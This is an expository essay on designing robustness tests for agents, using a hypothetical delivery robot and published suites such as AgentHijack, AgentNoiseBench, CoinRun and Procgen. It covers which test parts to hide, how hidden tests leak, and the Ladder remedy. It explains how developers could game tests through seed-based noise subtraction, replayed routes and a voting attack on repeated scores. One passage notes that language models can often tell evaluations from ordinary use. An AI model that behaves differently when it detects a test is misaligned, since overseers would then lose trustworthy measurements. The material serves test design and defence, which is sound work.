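Reference results let developers check their own set-up. According to MMDetection, a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, keeps 50.2% of its clean accuracy under the 15 corruptions. A team that runs the same detector and gets 35% probably has an error in its installation. The results also show what makes a detector more robust. Five detectors that use the same image network, ResNet-50, range from 35.6 to 41.2 points on clean images, yet all of them keep about 50% of their clean score under corruption. The best system listed, which has a larger and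 more flexible image network, keeps 64.7%. A developer who responds by using a better image network has made a real improvement to the detector.

### A generator instead of a list

Test conditions drawn from a generator aren't fixed until the tester makes the draws, even if everyone can read the generator's code, whereas conditions on a list are fixed before developers start work.

A developer can tune to each of the delivery robot's 40 fixed conditions. At 1,000 practice runs of three minutes each, all 40 take 2,000 simulated hours, or 20 hours on a simulator that runs 100 times faster than real time. Now suppose a generator picks two of the eight families, a severity for each, one of 60 start times and one of 10 durations, with both corruptions starting and ending together. (Severity for blackouts and freezes then has to mean something other than duration, such as the share of frames affected.)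 The number of possible conditions is

$$\binom{8}{2}\times 5^2\times 60\times 10 = 28\times 25\times 600 = 420{,}000$$

Tuning to each of these in the same way would take 24 years, or nine days for a company with a thousand machines. But such a company would have no reason to tune to them one at a time, and would instead train one control program on random draws from the generator. A program that copes with the generator's whole range has much of the robustness the tester wants.

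Many of the 420,000 conditions are near-duplicates. A camera that freezes at second 31 in an empty corridor causes the same difficulty as one that freezes at second 32. Perhaps only four phases of a delivery, three fault lengths, and two severity levels for each family matter. That would leave $28\times 4\times 3\times 2^2 = 1{,}344$ distinct conditions.

This changes how well random practice covers the test. If $K$ equally likely conditions really differ and a developer practices on $n$ random draws, the chance that a new draw resembles one of them is

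$$P = 1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^n \approx 1-e^{-n/K}$$

With $K = 420{,}000$ and 1,000 practice draws, the chance is 0.2%. With $K = 1{,}344$ it is 52%, and 4,000 draws raise it to 95%. The objection is therefore right that 420,000 exaggerates the variety. But 1,344 is still over 30 times the length of the list, and the developer has to handle all of these conditions with one program. A more serious limit is that all 420,000 conditions come from the same eight families.

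Nobody can calculate $K$ from the code alone, because it depends on which differences between draws affect the agent's performance. A tester can estimate $K$ by training agents on increasing numbers of draws and noting when their scores on new draws match their scores on the training draws.

### How many conditions an agent needs to practice on

Researchers at OpenAI ran experiments of this kind with video games in 2018 and 2019. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin at the end of a level. A program generates each level from one of $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) seeds. The researchers trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on a new random level in every game, then tested all nine on levels they had never played.

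Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and the difference was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent with unlimited levels, which played about two million, did best on the test. Thousands of training levels seem like a lot for such a simple game, and earlier work on transfer had used far fewer.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with Procgen, a set of 16 games with public level generators. They varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels, and agents needed as many as 10,000 to score about as well on new levels as on training levels. In many games, a larger training set eventually improved scores on the training levels too. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum.

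Their most relevant experiment for a sensor test used a fixed order of levels. The agent always began with the same level and moved to the next when it succeeded. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, which looked like progress. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the game. A sensor test that repeats the same faults at the same moments in every run risks the same result.

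These numbers come from older work and don't transfer directly to robots. The networks were small by current standards, and in both papers larger ones did better on new levels, so a modern agent might need fewer training levels. Faults also differ from levels, because a robot that has learned to stop when it can't see doesn't need to practice on the details of each blackout. Still, 40 practice conditions are so far below the thousands of levels those agents needed that a developer should get the generator too.

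New draws from a public generator measure whether an agent has learned what that generator can produce. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a broader test, used in a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference, for which the organizers kept the 16 public games and created four more for the evaluation. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be a family outside the published eight.

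The quality of the generator matters as well as the number of draws. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on generated game levels and tested them on human-designed ones. Whether the skill carried over depended heavily on the generator's design. Half a million unrealistic sensor faults could therefore prepare a robot less well than a few hundred realistic ones. Publishing the generator at least lets outside engineers judge its realism.

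### Two suites for software agents

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) test agents that work on a computer. *AgentHijack* applies nine corruptions to 369 desktop tasks, for 3,321 test cases. The agent sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. Some corruptions disturb the picture, such as pop-up windows or a lower resolution. Others change the state of the computer, such as an accidental click, a lost network connection or a locked screen.

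The code, environment, data, baseline models and default settings are public. The defaults include 50 red stars on the screen and an accidental click at step three. Users can change them in a configuration file, so the suite could in principle generate new variants of the test, but the main results come from one fixed setting for each corruption.

Sun and colleagues also did what a developer with full access would do. They trained an agent on 128 of the benchmark's own tasks under random visual disturbances, and gave it a helper model called an onlooker, which checks the screen before work begins and describes what changes during it. Success rates compare as follows, in percent. The last column subtracts the 3.6 points that the agent gained on undisturbed tasks:

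| Condition | Original agent | Improved agent | Gain | Gain beyond the clean one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.2 | 27.8 | 3.6 | – |
| Pop-ups | 10.3 | 21.5 | 11.2 | 7.6 |
| Locked screen | 10.5 | 20.2 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Marks on screen | 23.3 | 27.3 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Subtitle | 22.8 | 26.5 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Minimized windows | 20.8 | 24.5 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Overlapping programs | 19.3 | 21.2 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
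| Accidental click | 22.5 | 24.4 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Lost network | 22.0 | 23.1 | 1.1 | −2.5 |
| Lower resolution | 11.7 | 12.5 | 0.8 | −2.8 |

With 369 tasks per condition, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so only the improvements on pop-ups and locked screens are large enough to distinguish from noise. The improvement on pop-ups probably reflects some real skill, because it persisted when the researchers changed the text in the window. The improvement on locked screens is more doubtful, because the onlooker's instructions name a login screen and a missing network connection as problems to look for, and these are the same two faults that the suite places in the computer before a task starts. The instructions would not help the agent recognize another fault, such as a full disk. By the publication criterion, the two fault names were risky to publish because a developer could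 paste them into a prompt.

This agent was still weak at low resolution after one round of training on the benchmark, so this is likely a real difficulty for it. The result for accidental clicks would be easier to spoil, because a developer could tell the agent to distrust any change after step three. Sun and colleagues' agent did not depend on such a rule, since it also beat the original when the click came at step six or twelve.

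*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use software tools, such as a flight-booking database, to answer users. Five kinds of noise affect the user's request and five affect the tool's reply. In one example, a customer asks how many suitcases a ticket includes. The database should return one, but under noise it may return three or an error message that the service is unavailable.

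A language model writes the noise. The researchers searched for a prompt $\theta$ for this model $G$ that would do the most damage $L$ to a strong reference agent $A$, such as OpenAI's o3, while leaving the task solvable:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; L\big(A,\,G(x;\theta)\big)\quad\text{with } G(x;\theta)\text{ solvable}$$

Here $x$ is the clean request or reply. They then froze the prompt and applied it to all 24 models and model variants in the test. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average, so the prompt evidently did not affect only the reference agent. Noise in tool replies did more harm than noise in requests. On one benchmark, τ²-Bench, tool noise cut GPT-4.1's success rate from 56% to 30%, but o3's only from 70% to 57%.

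Wang and colleagues publish the ten categories with examples and link to a code repository, but they leave training on such noise to future work, so it is a matter of judgment which results would survive it. Error messages did the most damage among the tool faults, and agents could probably learn to handle many of them by trying again or using another tool. That would be a real improvement, and it would shrink the measured drop. False replies are more open to gaming. Language models tend to repeat certain phrasings, so an agent trained on thousands of examples from one frozen prompt could learn to distrust that style instead of checking facts. An agent can often guess what a customer meant but not a baggage allowance, so the finding that tool noise hurts more than user noise is more likely to last.

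The detailed results also show why reference results should be public. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two DeepSeek models have the same six scores to two decimal places, with the same margins. GPT-3.5 Turbo's clean score is 0.44 on that set and 0.18 on the other, but its reported average over the two is 0.17, lower than either score. This is almost certainly a copying error, and outsiders can find it only because the full table is available.

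Access to the test noise doesn't always help agents do better on the test. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that improve by writing down reusable lessons from earlier tasks, and its data and noise generators are public. Learning without noise raised the agents' average performance by 2.6 to 6.5 points. When they learned under noise, they kept only 25.5% to 42.1% of that gain on clean tasks. In one spreadsheet experiment, agents that learned under the same noise used in the test did no better on the test than agents that learned without noise. That experiment used one method and one model, and its agents wrote notes instead of retraining their networks.

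### The argument from cryptography

Cryptographers have long preferred public designs with secret keys. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. Many people have to know a design, so it tends to leak, and replacing it is expensive, while a new key costs almost nothing. Experts can also find flaws in a public design before an enemy does.

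For a sensor test, the generator corresponds to the design and the seed to the key. The tester publishes the generator, keeps the seeds secret until the evaluation is over, and then releases them so anyone can reproduce the runs. The seed has to be long and unpredictable. CoinRun's 4.3 billion seeds would be too few, because a developer who saw one test level and could generate 10,000 levels a second would find its seed within five days. Modern ciphers use keys of at least 128 bits, which allow about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possibilities.

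A long seed can't create more variety than the generator contains. The delivery robot's 420,000 conditions amount to less than 19 bits, far too few for a cipher. A test can work with fewer possibilities because the developer's job is harder than a codebreaker's. A codebreaker can try keys until one works, but the developer gets no trials during the official run and has to prepare the robot for most of the conditions that could come up.

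The analogy with a cryptographic key fails for new corruption families. A key is random, so the chance of guessing it is known and tiny, but developers may think of the same new failure mode as the tester because they read the same papers and repair the same robots. For example, an engineer who has worked in a busy warehouse may well guess that another robot's lidar will dazzle the sensor. If the tester picks a hidden fault from Possenti and colleagues' public toolkit, a developer can train on all 94 routines in it. An inexact guess can also help a developer, whereas a key with one wrong bit is useless. When the four-legged robot trained on Gaussian noise faced flying pixels, it got about three quarters of the benefit of training on flying pixels directly.

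A correct guess does less harm here than in cryptography, though, where someone who guesses a key can read the messages. A developer who guesses that lidars dazzle one another, and trains the robot for it, makes the robot better at handling that fault. The tester loses only the chance to find out how the robot copes with a fault its developers had not thought of.

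## Which parts must stay undisclosed?

Most of the details that fail the publication criterion are specific values, such as the second at which the delivery robot's camera freezes. The tester can release these once every developer has submitted a final program and the runs are over. The tester also withholds some corruption families to see how robots respond to unforeseen faults. These must stay secret for longer, though not forever, because they can't serve that purpose once they are public.

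### Seeds and episodes

Under Gaussian noise, a program that has the generator's code and the seed can compute the error in each reading and subtract it to recover the correct reading exactly, however severe the noise. If the simulator also behaves identically every time, a developer can search for a sequence of wheel commands that delivers the parcel, and a robot that replays it would pass every camera and lidar test without using either sensor.

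The tester can publish the seeds after the last run. The tester should draw severities from a continuous range, because a developer could tune a program to the five listed lidar delays and it could still fail at a delay of 300 milliseconds. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) compared people with neural networks over the full range of visible image degradation. The gap between them was larger than earlier tests had found, especially for blur, and the results indicate that testing only part of the range can bias a robustness estimate.

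An evaluation episode is one complete assignment, with its building, starting point, destination and passers-by. Suppose a developer knows that the robot will carry a parcel 30 m down a straight corridor. With an odometry error of 1%, the robot can cover that distance with its camera and lidar off and stop about 30 cm too early or too late. Each degree of heading error puts it about 50 cm further to one side. In a wide corridor that may well be accurate enough, so the test would measure the developer's knowledge of the route.

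Episodes also have to stay hidden until the run, but the tester may want to release them later than the seeds because a new building takes far more work to make than a new seed. It makes sense to keep using the old building until a replacement is ready. The tester should also run every hidden episode once without faults. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a robot failed because of the fault or because it couldn't find the room.

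### Start times

A fixed start time is the easiest cue to exploit, and drawing the start at random does not remove the problem completely. The delivery robot's generator has 60 equally likely start times spread over a run of $T = 180$ seconds. If no fault has occurred by time $t$, the chance that one starts within the next $\Delta$ seconds is roughly

$$P = \frac{\Delta}{T-t}$$

The chance that a fault will occur in the next ten seconds, if it hasn't already, is 6% at the start of the run and 33% after 150 seconds. A robot could therefore drive normally at first and grow more cautious as the run goes on, which would be pointless in a real office.

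Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, planned tests for a simulated fighter jet under SAIL-ON, the DARPA program whose Monopoly test hid the game in which the rules changed. They suggest a Poisson distribution for rare events such as sensor failures. If failures occur at a constant average rate $\lambda$, the chance of one within the next $\Delta$ seconds is

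$$P = 1-e^{-\lambda\Delta}$$

The chance of a fault does not depend on the elapsed time $t$. At an average of one fault per 100 seconds, the chance of a fault in the next ten seconds is always 9.5%, so tracking the time doesn't help the robot predict the next one. The tester can publish the rate and hide only the faults' start times, and only until the run.

At this rate, 17% of three-minute runs contain no fault, so the tester can see whether a robot is needlessly slow when nothing is wrong. Fault durations need to be random too. If every freeze lasted four seconds, a robot could wait four seconds and drive on without checking that its camera had recovered.

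### Combinations of faults

The delivery robot's original test suite never applied two corruptions at once. A developer who knows this can compare the position estimates from the camera, the lidar and the wheel odometry, and discard whichever one disagrees with the other two. This method fails when two sensors are wrong in the same way. At 1 m/s, a lidar with a 0.8-second delay places the robot 80 cm behind its true position, and so does a camera that froze 0.8 seconds ago. The robot then discards the wheel odometry, even though it is correct.

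Kirdwichai and colleagues describe the same weakness within a single depth image. The vision network on their legged robot divides the image into 24 cells, makes a prediction from each one, and discards cells whose predictions are far from the median of the others. The median stays reliable with up to 11 corrupted cells. But if a corruption shifts many predictions together, the predictions may still agree and the network may fail to detect the corruption.

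The newer generator applies two corruptions at once, but they always start and end together, which gives a robot another shortcut. The robot can easily see when a camera blackout ends but has trouble detecting when a wheel-odometry error ends, so it can take the return of the image as a signal that its odometry is right again. The generator should draw each fault's start and duration separately. The tester can publish that any two fault families may overlap, and keep the actual pairs and their timing hidden until the run.

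Real sensors rarely fail together by pure coincidence. Suppose a camera and a lidar each fail independently once per 1,000 hours, for eight seconds at a time. The failures overlap at an average rate of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1000}\right)^2\times\frac{8+8}{3600}\approx 4.4\times10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

or once in about 225 million hours. A shared cause, such as a loose power cable or an overloaded computer, makes joint failures far more common. A realistic generator would therefore favor pairs with a plausible shared cause.

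### Faults timed to the task

A camera failure matters most when someone is about to step in front of the robot, but random timing seldom produces this case. If the robot has 1.5 seconds to notice a person, a randomly timed camera failure starts within that interval in about 0.8% of three-minute runs. The tester therefore has to time some of the faults deliberately, for example by making the simulator cut the camera when a person comes within 3 m.

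In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) went further by designing every changed task so that no solution avoids the change. They tested agents on the video game Angry Birds with unfamiliar changes to its objects and physics. Their example of an unavoidable change is a bowling lane that becomes slippery, since the ball has to roll on it. They split each task's solution into initial, middle and final phases and made the change affect at least one of them. By this standard, freezing the delivery robot's camera while it waits for an elevator is a poor test, because the robot can complete the delivery without dealing with the fault.

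Aimed faults make it trivial to detect that something is wrong because the usual solution stops working. Gamage and colleagues point out that testers can measure detection in separate trials where the usual solution still works. For the delivery robot, these could be runs where one of two redundant sensors drifts slightly and the parcel still arrives.

If developers knew that the camera fails when a person is 3 m away, they could make the robot brake for everyone at 3.5 m. The robot would pass a test with one pedestrian per run, but it would hardly move in a busy office. The tester can announce that some faults coincide with dangerous moments, and choose a new random trigger distance for each run. The test should also include some people without faults and some faults without people, so that the robot can't use one to predict the other.

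### Whole families kept back

Hidden draws do not show how a robot responds to a type of fault its developers did not expect. Mintun and colleagues argue that researchers need a test set of corruption types in addition to the usual test set of images. They point out that a network may learn from thousands of photographs but is usually exposed to only a handful of corruption types.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early test of this kind for image classifiers. The test includes 19 attacks, 18 of them new, such as overlaying wood grain, snowflakes or colored polygons (figures from the 2023 revision). These attacks adjust their settings, within a fixed limit, to make the classifier as wrong as possible, whereas ordinary corruptions use random settings.

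Kaufmann and colleagues chose eight attacks for the score because they were varied and worked against both small and large models. Developers may tune their defenses on the other eleven. The code for all 19 is public, so the only safeguard is a rule against using the eight scored attacks while building a defense.

The table compares percent accuracy on clean images, on a standard attack that changes every pixel slightly, and on the eight unforeseen attacks. ConvNeXt is a newer image network than ResNet-50.

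| Network and training | Clean | Standard attack | Eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained against a limited change to each pixel | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained against a limited total change | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against a limited change to each pixel | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |

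The ranking of the two specially trained ResNet-50 networks reverses between the standard attack and the unforeseen ones. ConvNeXt-V2-large, which had no training against attacks, fails completely against the standard attack but beats both of them on the unforeseen attacks. A test of the standard attack alone would have ranked it last, tied with the ordinary ResNet-50.

These scores are low partly because the attacks search for the worst case. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix removed 9.4 points of error on Mintun and colleagues' new random corruptions, but raised accuracy on the eight attacks only from 1.0% to 1.8%. Sensor faults such as mud on a lens aren't chosen to do the most damage, so a robot should find most unforeseen faults easier to handle than these attacks. A sensor tester can still use Kaufmann and colleagues' method of writing many varied families, scoring some and releasing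 others for practice in handling the unfamiliar.

Later work has extended the idea. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses 23 types of perturbation on six datasets to test which design choices help against types missing from training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) proposes a way to update a network as new attacks appear. A robot's developers would also update their network when a tester releases a hidden family.

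### Two questions, two scores

Hidden draws from published families show whether developers have given the robot the skills the tester announced, while hidden families show how it responds to unannounced faults. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

Kirdwichai and colleagues trained two versions of their vision network without any corrupted images, randomly masking parts of the network's internal features in one of them. Across their four corruption families, the robot averaged 74.4% success with masking and 72.7% without it. They then placed a pillar on either side of each hurdle, which left the best route unchanged. The pillars altered the scene rather than the sensor signal, but they produced depth images the robot had never seen. The version trained with masking succeeded in 63.8% of these trials and the other in 5.1%. A test limited to the four corruption families would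 have rated the two versions nearly equal.

Training on published corruptions sometimes improves performance just as much on withheld ones. In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) developed an add-on for software that maps a car's surroundings from six cameras. It predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's motion, then uses the prediction to repair a corrupted map. They trained it on five corruptions and tested it on those and five others. With one mapping system, the add-on raised the average overlap between predicted and actual vehicle positions from 10.0% to 29.0% on the training corruptions and from 9.2% to 28.8% on the others, a slightly larger gain.

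Some of the new corruptions in the test closely resembled those in training, so the result is weaker evidence of generality than it looks. The "bright" corruption in training multiplied image brightness by 1.3 to 2.2, and the "dark" corruption in the test multiplied it by 0.3 to 0.85, so both change the same parameter. Lost frames (in training) and crashed cameras (in the test) both remove the correct image from some of the six cameras. Gaussian noise has no obvious counterpart in training, yet the system scored 28.3% on it. Its scores on all seven weather, lighting and sensor corruptions lie between 28.2% and 28.4%, which suggests that it relies mainly on its own prediction and would cope with many other camera faults too.

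A tester should therefore choose hidden families that differ from the published ones, and use as many as possible. More runs cannot make up for too few families. The four scores behind Kirdwichai and colleagues' average of 74.4% range from 47.6% to 93.0%. Each score is accurate to within 5 points, but they have a standard deviation of 21.8 points. If we treat the four families as a random sample of all possible ones, the 95% interval for the average is

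$$74.4 \pm 3.18\times\frac{21.8}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 74 \pm 35$$

where 3.18 is the factor for a sample of four. Nobody draws fault families at random, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how little two or three hidden families can establish about generality.

The tester should publish separate scores for runs with hidden draws and runs with hidden families, and set a minimum for each, because a combined average can hide poor performance on unfamiliar faults. Suppose a test has 900 runs with hidden draws and 100 with hidden families. Robot A succeeds in 88% of the first group and 30% of the second, while robot B succeeds in 76% and 62%. Robot A has the higher overall average, 82% to 75%, even though it fails in 70% of the runs with unfamiliar faults.

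The two scores can also define success differently. We can reasonably expect a robot to finish its delivery despite a fault on the published list, but a safe stop should count as a success when the fault is unforeseen. In their survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) note that the safety standard ISO 21448 emphasizes detecting when a system has left the conditions it was designed for and then falling back on safe behavior. A robot that stops at every minor sensor disturbance would score well on unforeseen faults, so the minimum for fault-free deliveries has to be high enough to rule it out.

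### Can the agent tell that it is in a test?

Volkswagen's software recognized a laboratory test by its cues, and a simulated sensor test may contain many more. Zhuo and colleagues simulate a crashed camera by setting every pixel to the minimum value. Suppose each pixel of a real covered camera independently had a 99.9% chance of reading exactly zero. The chance that all 307,200 pixels in a 640 by 480 image read zero would be $0.999^{307{,}200}$, or about $10^{-133}$. An agent that receives an entirely black image can therefore be sure that it is in a simulation, unless real cameras on the same robot also send blank frames when they fail. Subtler cues include noise that has exactly the same strength in every frame and faults that always begin on a whole second.

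Research published in 2025 and 2026 found that large language models can often distinguish evaluations from ordinary use.

A tester can look for cues by training a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into groups, to tell test runs from ordinary practice runs. The tester records several thousand test runs and as many practice runs in the same simulator, and cuts each test recording off before the first fault. The classifier learns from most of the recordings and then sorts the rest. All recordings from one run have to go into the same set, because neighboring frames are nearly identical and the classifier could memorize them.

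If nothing distinguishes test recordings from practice recordings, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 400 held-out recordings, half of each kind, the standard error is 2.5 points. An accuracy of 52% is therefore consistent with chance, but 60% means that the two kinds differ in some detectable way. The tester can then find which sensor or which seconds the classifier relies on, remove the cue and train a new classifier.

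Faults need a different comparison, because a robot is supposed to notice them. The tester trains a classifier to distinguish simulated faults from recordings of real faults on the same type of sensor. If the classifier can identify simulated blackouts by their exact zeros, the tester should add a real camera's read noise. Rendered images usually differ from photographs in many other ways, so the tester should create the simulated faults by applying the formula to clean recordings from the real sensor.

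A classifier that fails to find a cue doesn't prove that there is none. Kirdwichai and colleagues measured how well the number of discarded cells distinguishes corrupted frames from clean ones. They used a measure called AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing:

| Corruption | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Strip hiding part of the view | 0.95 |
| Missing patches | 0.94 |
| Flying pixels | 0.73 |
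| Gaussian noise | 0.51 |

A classifier trained on Gaussian noise with a spread of 15 cm would probably detect it at once. The cell count does not detect it because the noise affects the whole image in the same way. A tester should therefore try several kinds of classifier, including one at least as capable as the agent's own vision network.

Even a cue that a classifier can find does no harm if the agent ignores it. To check whether the agent does, the tester can add the cue to practice runs that contain no fault. For instance, if the robot slows down whenever such a run begins with the test's start-up message, it is reacting to the test.

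### Are hidden families fair?

A developer whose robot fails on a hidden fault family can object, with some justification, that the fault was arbitrary or that no real sensor could produce it. One of Kaufmann and colleagues' eight attacks covers the image with a kaleidoscope of colored polygons, which no camera fault does. Zhuo and colleagues replace a lost frame with an image from another camera, so the car may receive a view of the road behind it instead of the road ahead. Mixed-up cables could cause this, but it is an odd model of a lost frame. *RoboBEV* (2023), whose protocol they follow, describes the same corruption as a test of whether a system can use the last frame from the same camera.

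Performance on realistic-looking corruptions can also be a poor predictor of performance under real conditions. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites earlier work that found that in networks trained from scratch, robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness to natural changes in images.

A tester can require evidence for each hidden fault family before using it. Repair logs and incident reports can show that the fault has happened, and a recording of a real case can show whether the simulation resembles it. Engineers with no stake in any competing robot can review this evidence in confidence. They should also confirm that the remaining signals are enough to finish the delivery or stop safely. Gamage and colleagues made a similar check by having people play their altered game, and the people adapted better and faster than the agents.

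Basing a fault family on field data makes it more credible but also easier for developers to guess, since they have repair logs too. Pooling logs from several manufacturers reduces this problem, because a fault familiar to one company may be new to the others. But requiring a documented case would exclude faults that have not happened yet. If a fault never appears in 100,000 hours of operation, its rate is probably below one per 33,000 hours. It could still occur up to 60 times a year in a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year. The tester might therefore accept a few families based on engineering analysis alone and report their scores separately.

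A trial on a real robot is the strongest evidence that a hidden condition exposes a real weakness. Kirdwichai and colleagues built physical versions of their hurdles and pillars, using cardboard for the pillars. Two competing control systems crossed plain hurdles in a combined nine out of ten trials but failed all ten trials with pillars. The robot with the new network succeeded in all five of its trials with pillars. The samples are small, but the results make it hard to dismiss the weakness as a product of the simulator.

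### The delivery robot's suite, completed

Suppose the testing body announces the delivery robot's test on 1 March 2027, collects the final programs on 1 September and finishes all runs by 15 September. It withholds four families: interference from another robot's lidar, camera frames that arrive in the wrong order, condensation on the lens, and a clock error that gives lidar scans the wrong timestamps. It keeps their code in a private module, separate from the public generator.

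| Component | Public or hidden | Reason | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor interface, simulator and practice buildings | Public | Developers need them to connect and debug the robot | 1 March 2027 |
| Eight corruption families, with formulas and severity ranges | Public | Training on them also helps the robot at work | 1 March 2027 |
| Generator, including fault rates and the rule that any two families may overlap | Public | Thousands of practice draws reward general skill | 1 March 2027 |
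| The 40 original conditions, with reference results | Public, for practice only | Developers can find errors in their set-up | 1 March 2027 |
| Scoring rules and the minimum for each score | Public | Developers know what the tester wants | 1 March 2027 |
| Seeds and draws | Hidden | A program could subtract the noise or replay a route | 16 September 2027 |
| Start time and duration of each fault | Hidden | The robot could slow down just in time | 16 September 2027 |
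| Pairs of faults in each run | Hidden | One fault could reveal the other | 16 September 2027 |
| Trigger distances for faults timed to people | Hidden | The robot could brake just before its camera fails | 16 September 2027 |
| Test buildings and destinations | Hidden | The robot could find its way from memory | When new buildings are ready, planned for March 2028 |
| Four additional corruption families | Hidden | Developers could train for them, and they would no longer be unforeseen | When the tester retires each one, by March 2030 at the latest |

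## How do hidden parts leak, and how can they be replaced?

Suppose the delivery robot's tester repeats the test every September and keeps some of the four hidden corruption families in use until 2030. Developers will learn about them during those years. Each score reveals a little about the conditions behind it, and the test material can leak through a network connection, a log file or an employee. The tester can slow these leaks but will eventually have to replace whatever it hides.

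### What repeated scores give away

Many contests let developers submit trial versions, as CARLA does up to 20 times a month. If the tester scores each version on the same 400 hidden runs and the robot's true success rate is 70%, the standard error of a score is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{400}}\approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 points. Now suppose a developer submits 20 versions that are all equally good. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score 1.87 standard errors too high on average, which is 4.3 points. (The factor 1.87 is the average of the largest of 20 draws from a standard bell curve.) The developer can then advertise a score of about 74% for a 70% robot without having cheated.

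Errors aren't independent when every version faces the same runs, because some runs are hard for all of them. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on the same photographs. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs on average, whereas independent mistakes would have produced 62%. If two versions of the robot disagree on 15% of runs, instead of the 42% that independence would give, the average excess shrinks to

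$$1.87\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{0.42}}\approx 2.6\text{ points}$$

The rest of the luck affects all 20 versions alike. An easy set of runs raises all their scores, which doesn't change their ranking but can let a weak robot pass.

A developer can do much worse damage by learning from the scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on contests where participants submit a list of yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits random lists, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each answer. With 400 answers and 200 random lists, the vote scores about 65%, although the attacker knows nothing about the subject and would score about 50% on new questions.

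A developer could carry out the same attack with a robot if the hidden runs never changed. The robot's program would compute a number from the first camera image and use it to choose between two strategies, such as stopping or driving on when the image looks wrong. The choice would be arbitrary but identical whenever that run came up, so the developer could use voting to find out which strategy suits each run. The tester can prevent this by drawing new runs for every submission, which the generator can produce easily. The errors then become independent again, so the best of 20 trial scores is more inflated than before. The tester can remove that inflation by testing the chosen version once more on new runs and publishing only the second score.

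Separate scores for each corruption reveal more than a total. If the 400 runs cover eight families with 50 runs each, every family score has a standard error of 6.5 points. A developer who sees all eight scores can take the blackout routine from one version and the frozen-frame routine from another, choosing the luckiest of 20 versions for each family. If the errors are independent, each family score and their average will be about 12 points too high, compared with 4.3 when the developer chooses by the total alone.

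Publishing a separate score for each hidden family also lets developers test their guesses about what it contains. If they train the robot to handle condensation and the score for "hidden family 3" jumps, they can tell that family 3 is condensation. ARC Prize reports only totals for its hidden tasks, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use*. The delivery robot's tester could publish each hidden family's score when retiring that family.

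### Reporting less often

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a rule they call the Ladder. The tester reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by more than a margin $\eta$, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In terms of success rates, if $S_t$ is the measured score of submission $t$ and $R_t$ is the score the developer sees, then

$$R_t=\begin{cases}S_t\text{ rounded to a multiple of }\eta & \text{if } S_t>R_{t-1}+\eta\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

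Suppose the margin is 5 points and four versions of the robot score 71%, 74%, 73% and 77%. The developer sees 70%, 70%, 70% and 75%. The developer can't see the small rise to 74% or the small drop to 73%, which are the fluctuations the voting attack depends on.

Scores lie between 0 and 100%, so a margin of 5 points allows at most 21 improvements, however often a developer submits. This limits how many different sequences of feedback a developer can see, and therefore how many different programs the feedback can lead to. The mathematical guarantee requires enough runs to score all of those programs accurately. Blum and Hardt's formula gives about 33,000 runs to keep the reported scores for 20 submissions within 10 points of the truth with 95% probability. If the developer had fixed all 20 versions in advance, 334 runs would be enough. The larger figure allows for a developer who makes the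 best possible use of the feedback, which few developers will come close to doing. A simulator that runs 100 times faster than real time can complete 33,000 three-minute runs in about 17 hours.

Choosing the margin in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. It compares two submissions run by run and reports the new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. Suppose the new robot scores 74% and the old one 70%, and they disagree on 15% of 400 runs. The standard error is then 1.9 points, so the tester reports the new score. The test is lenient, since a robot no better than the last will pass by chance about 15% of the time, but each lucky pass makes the next one harder.

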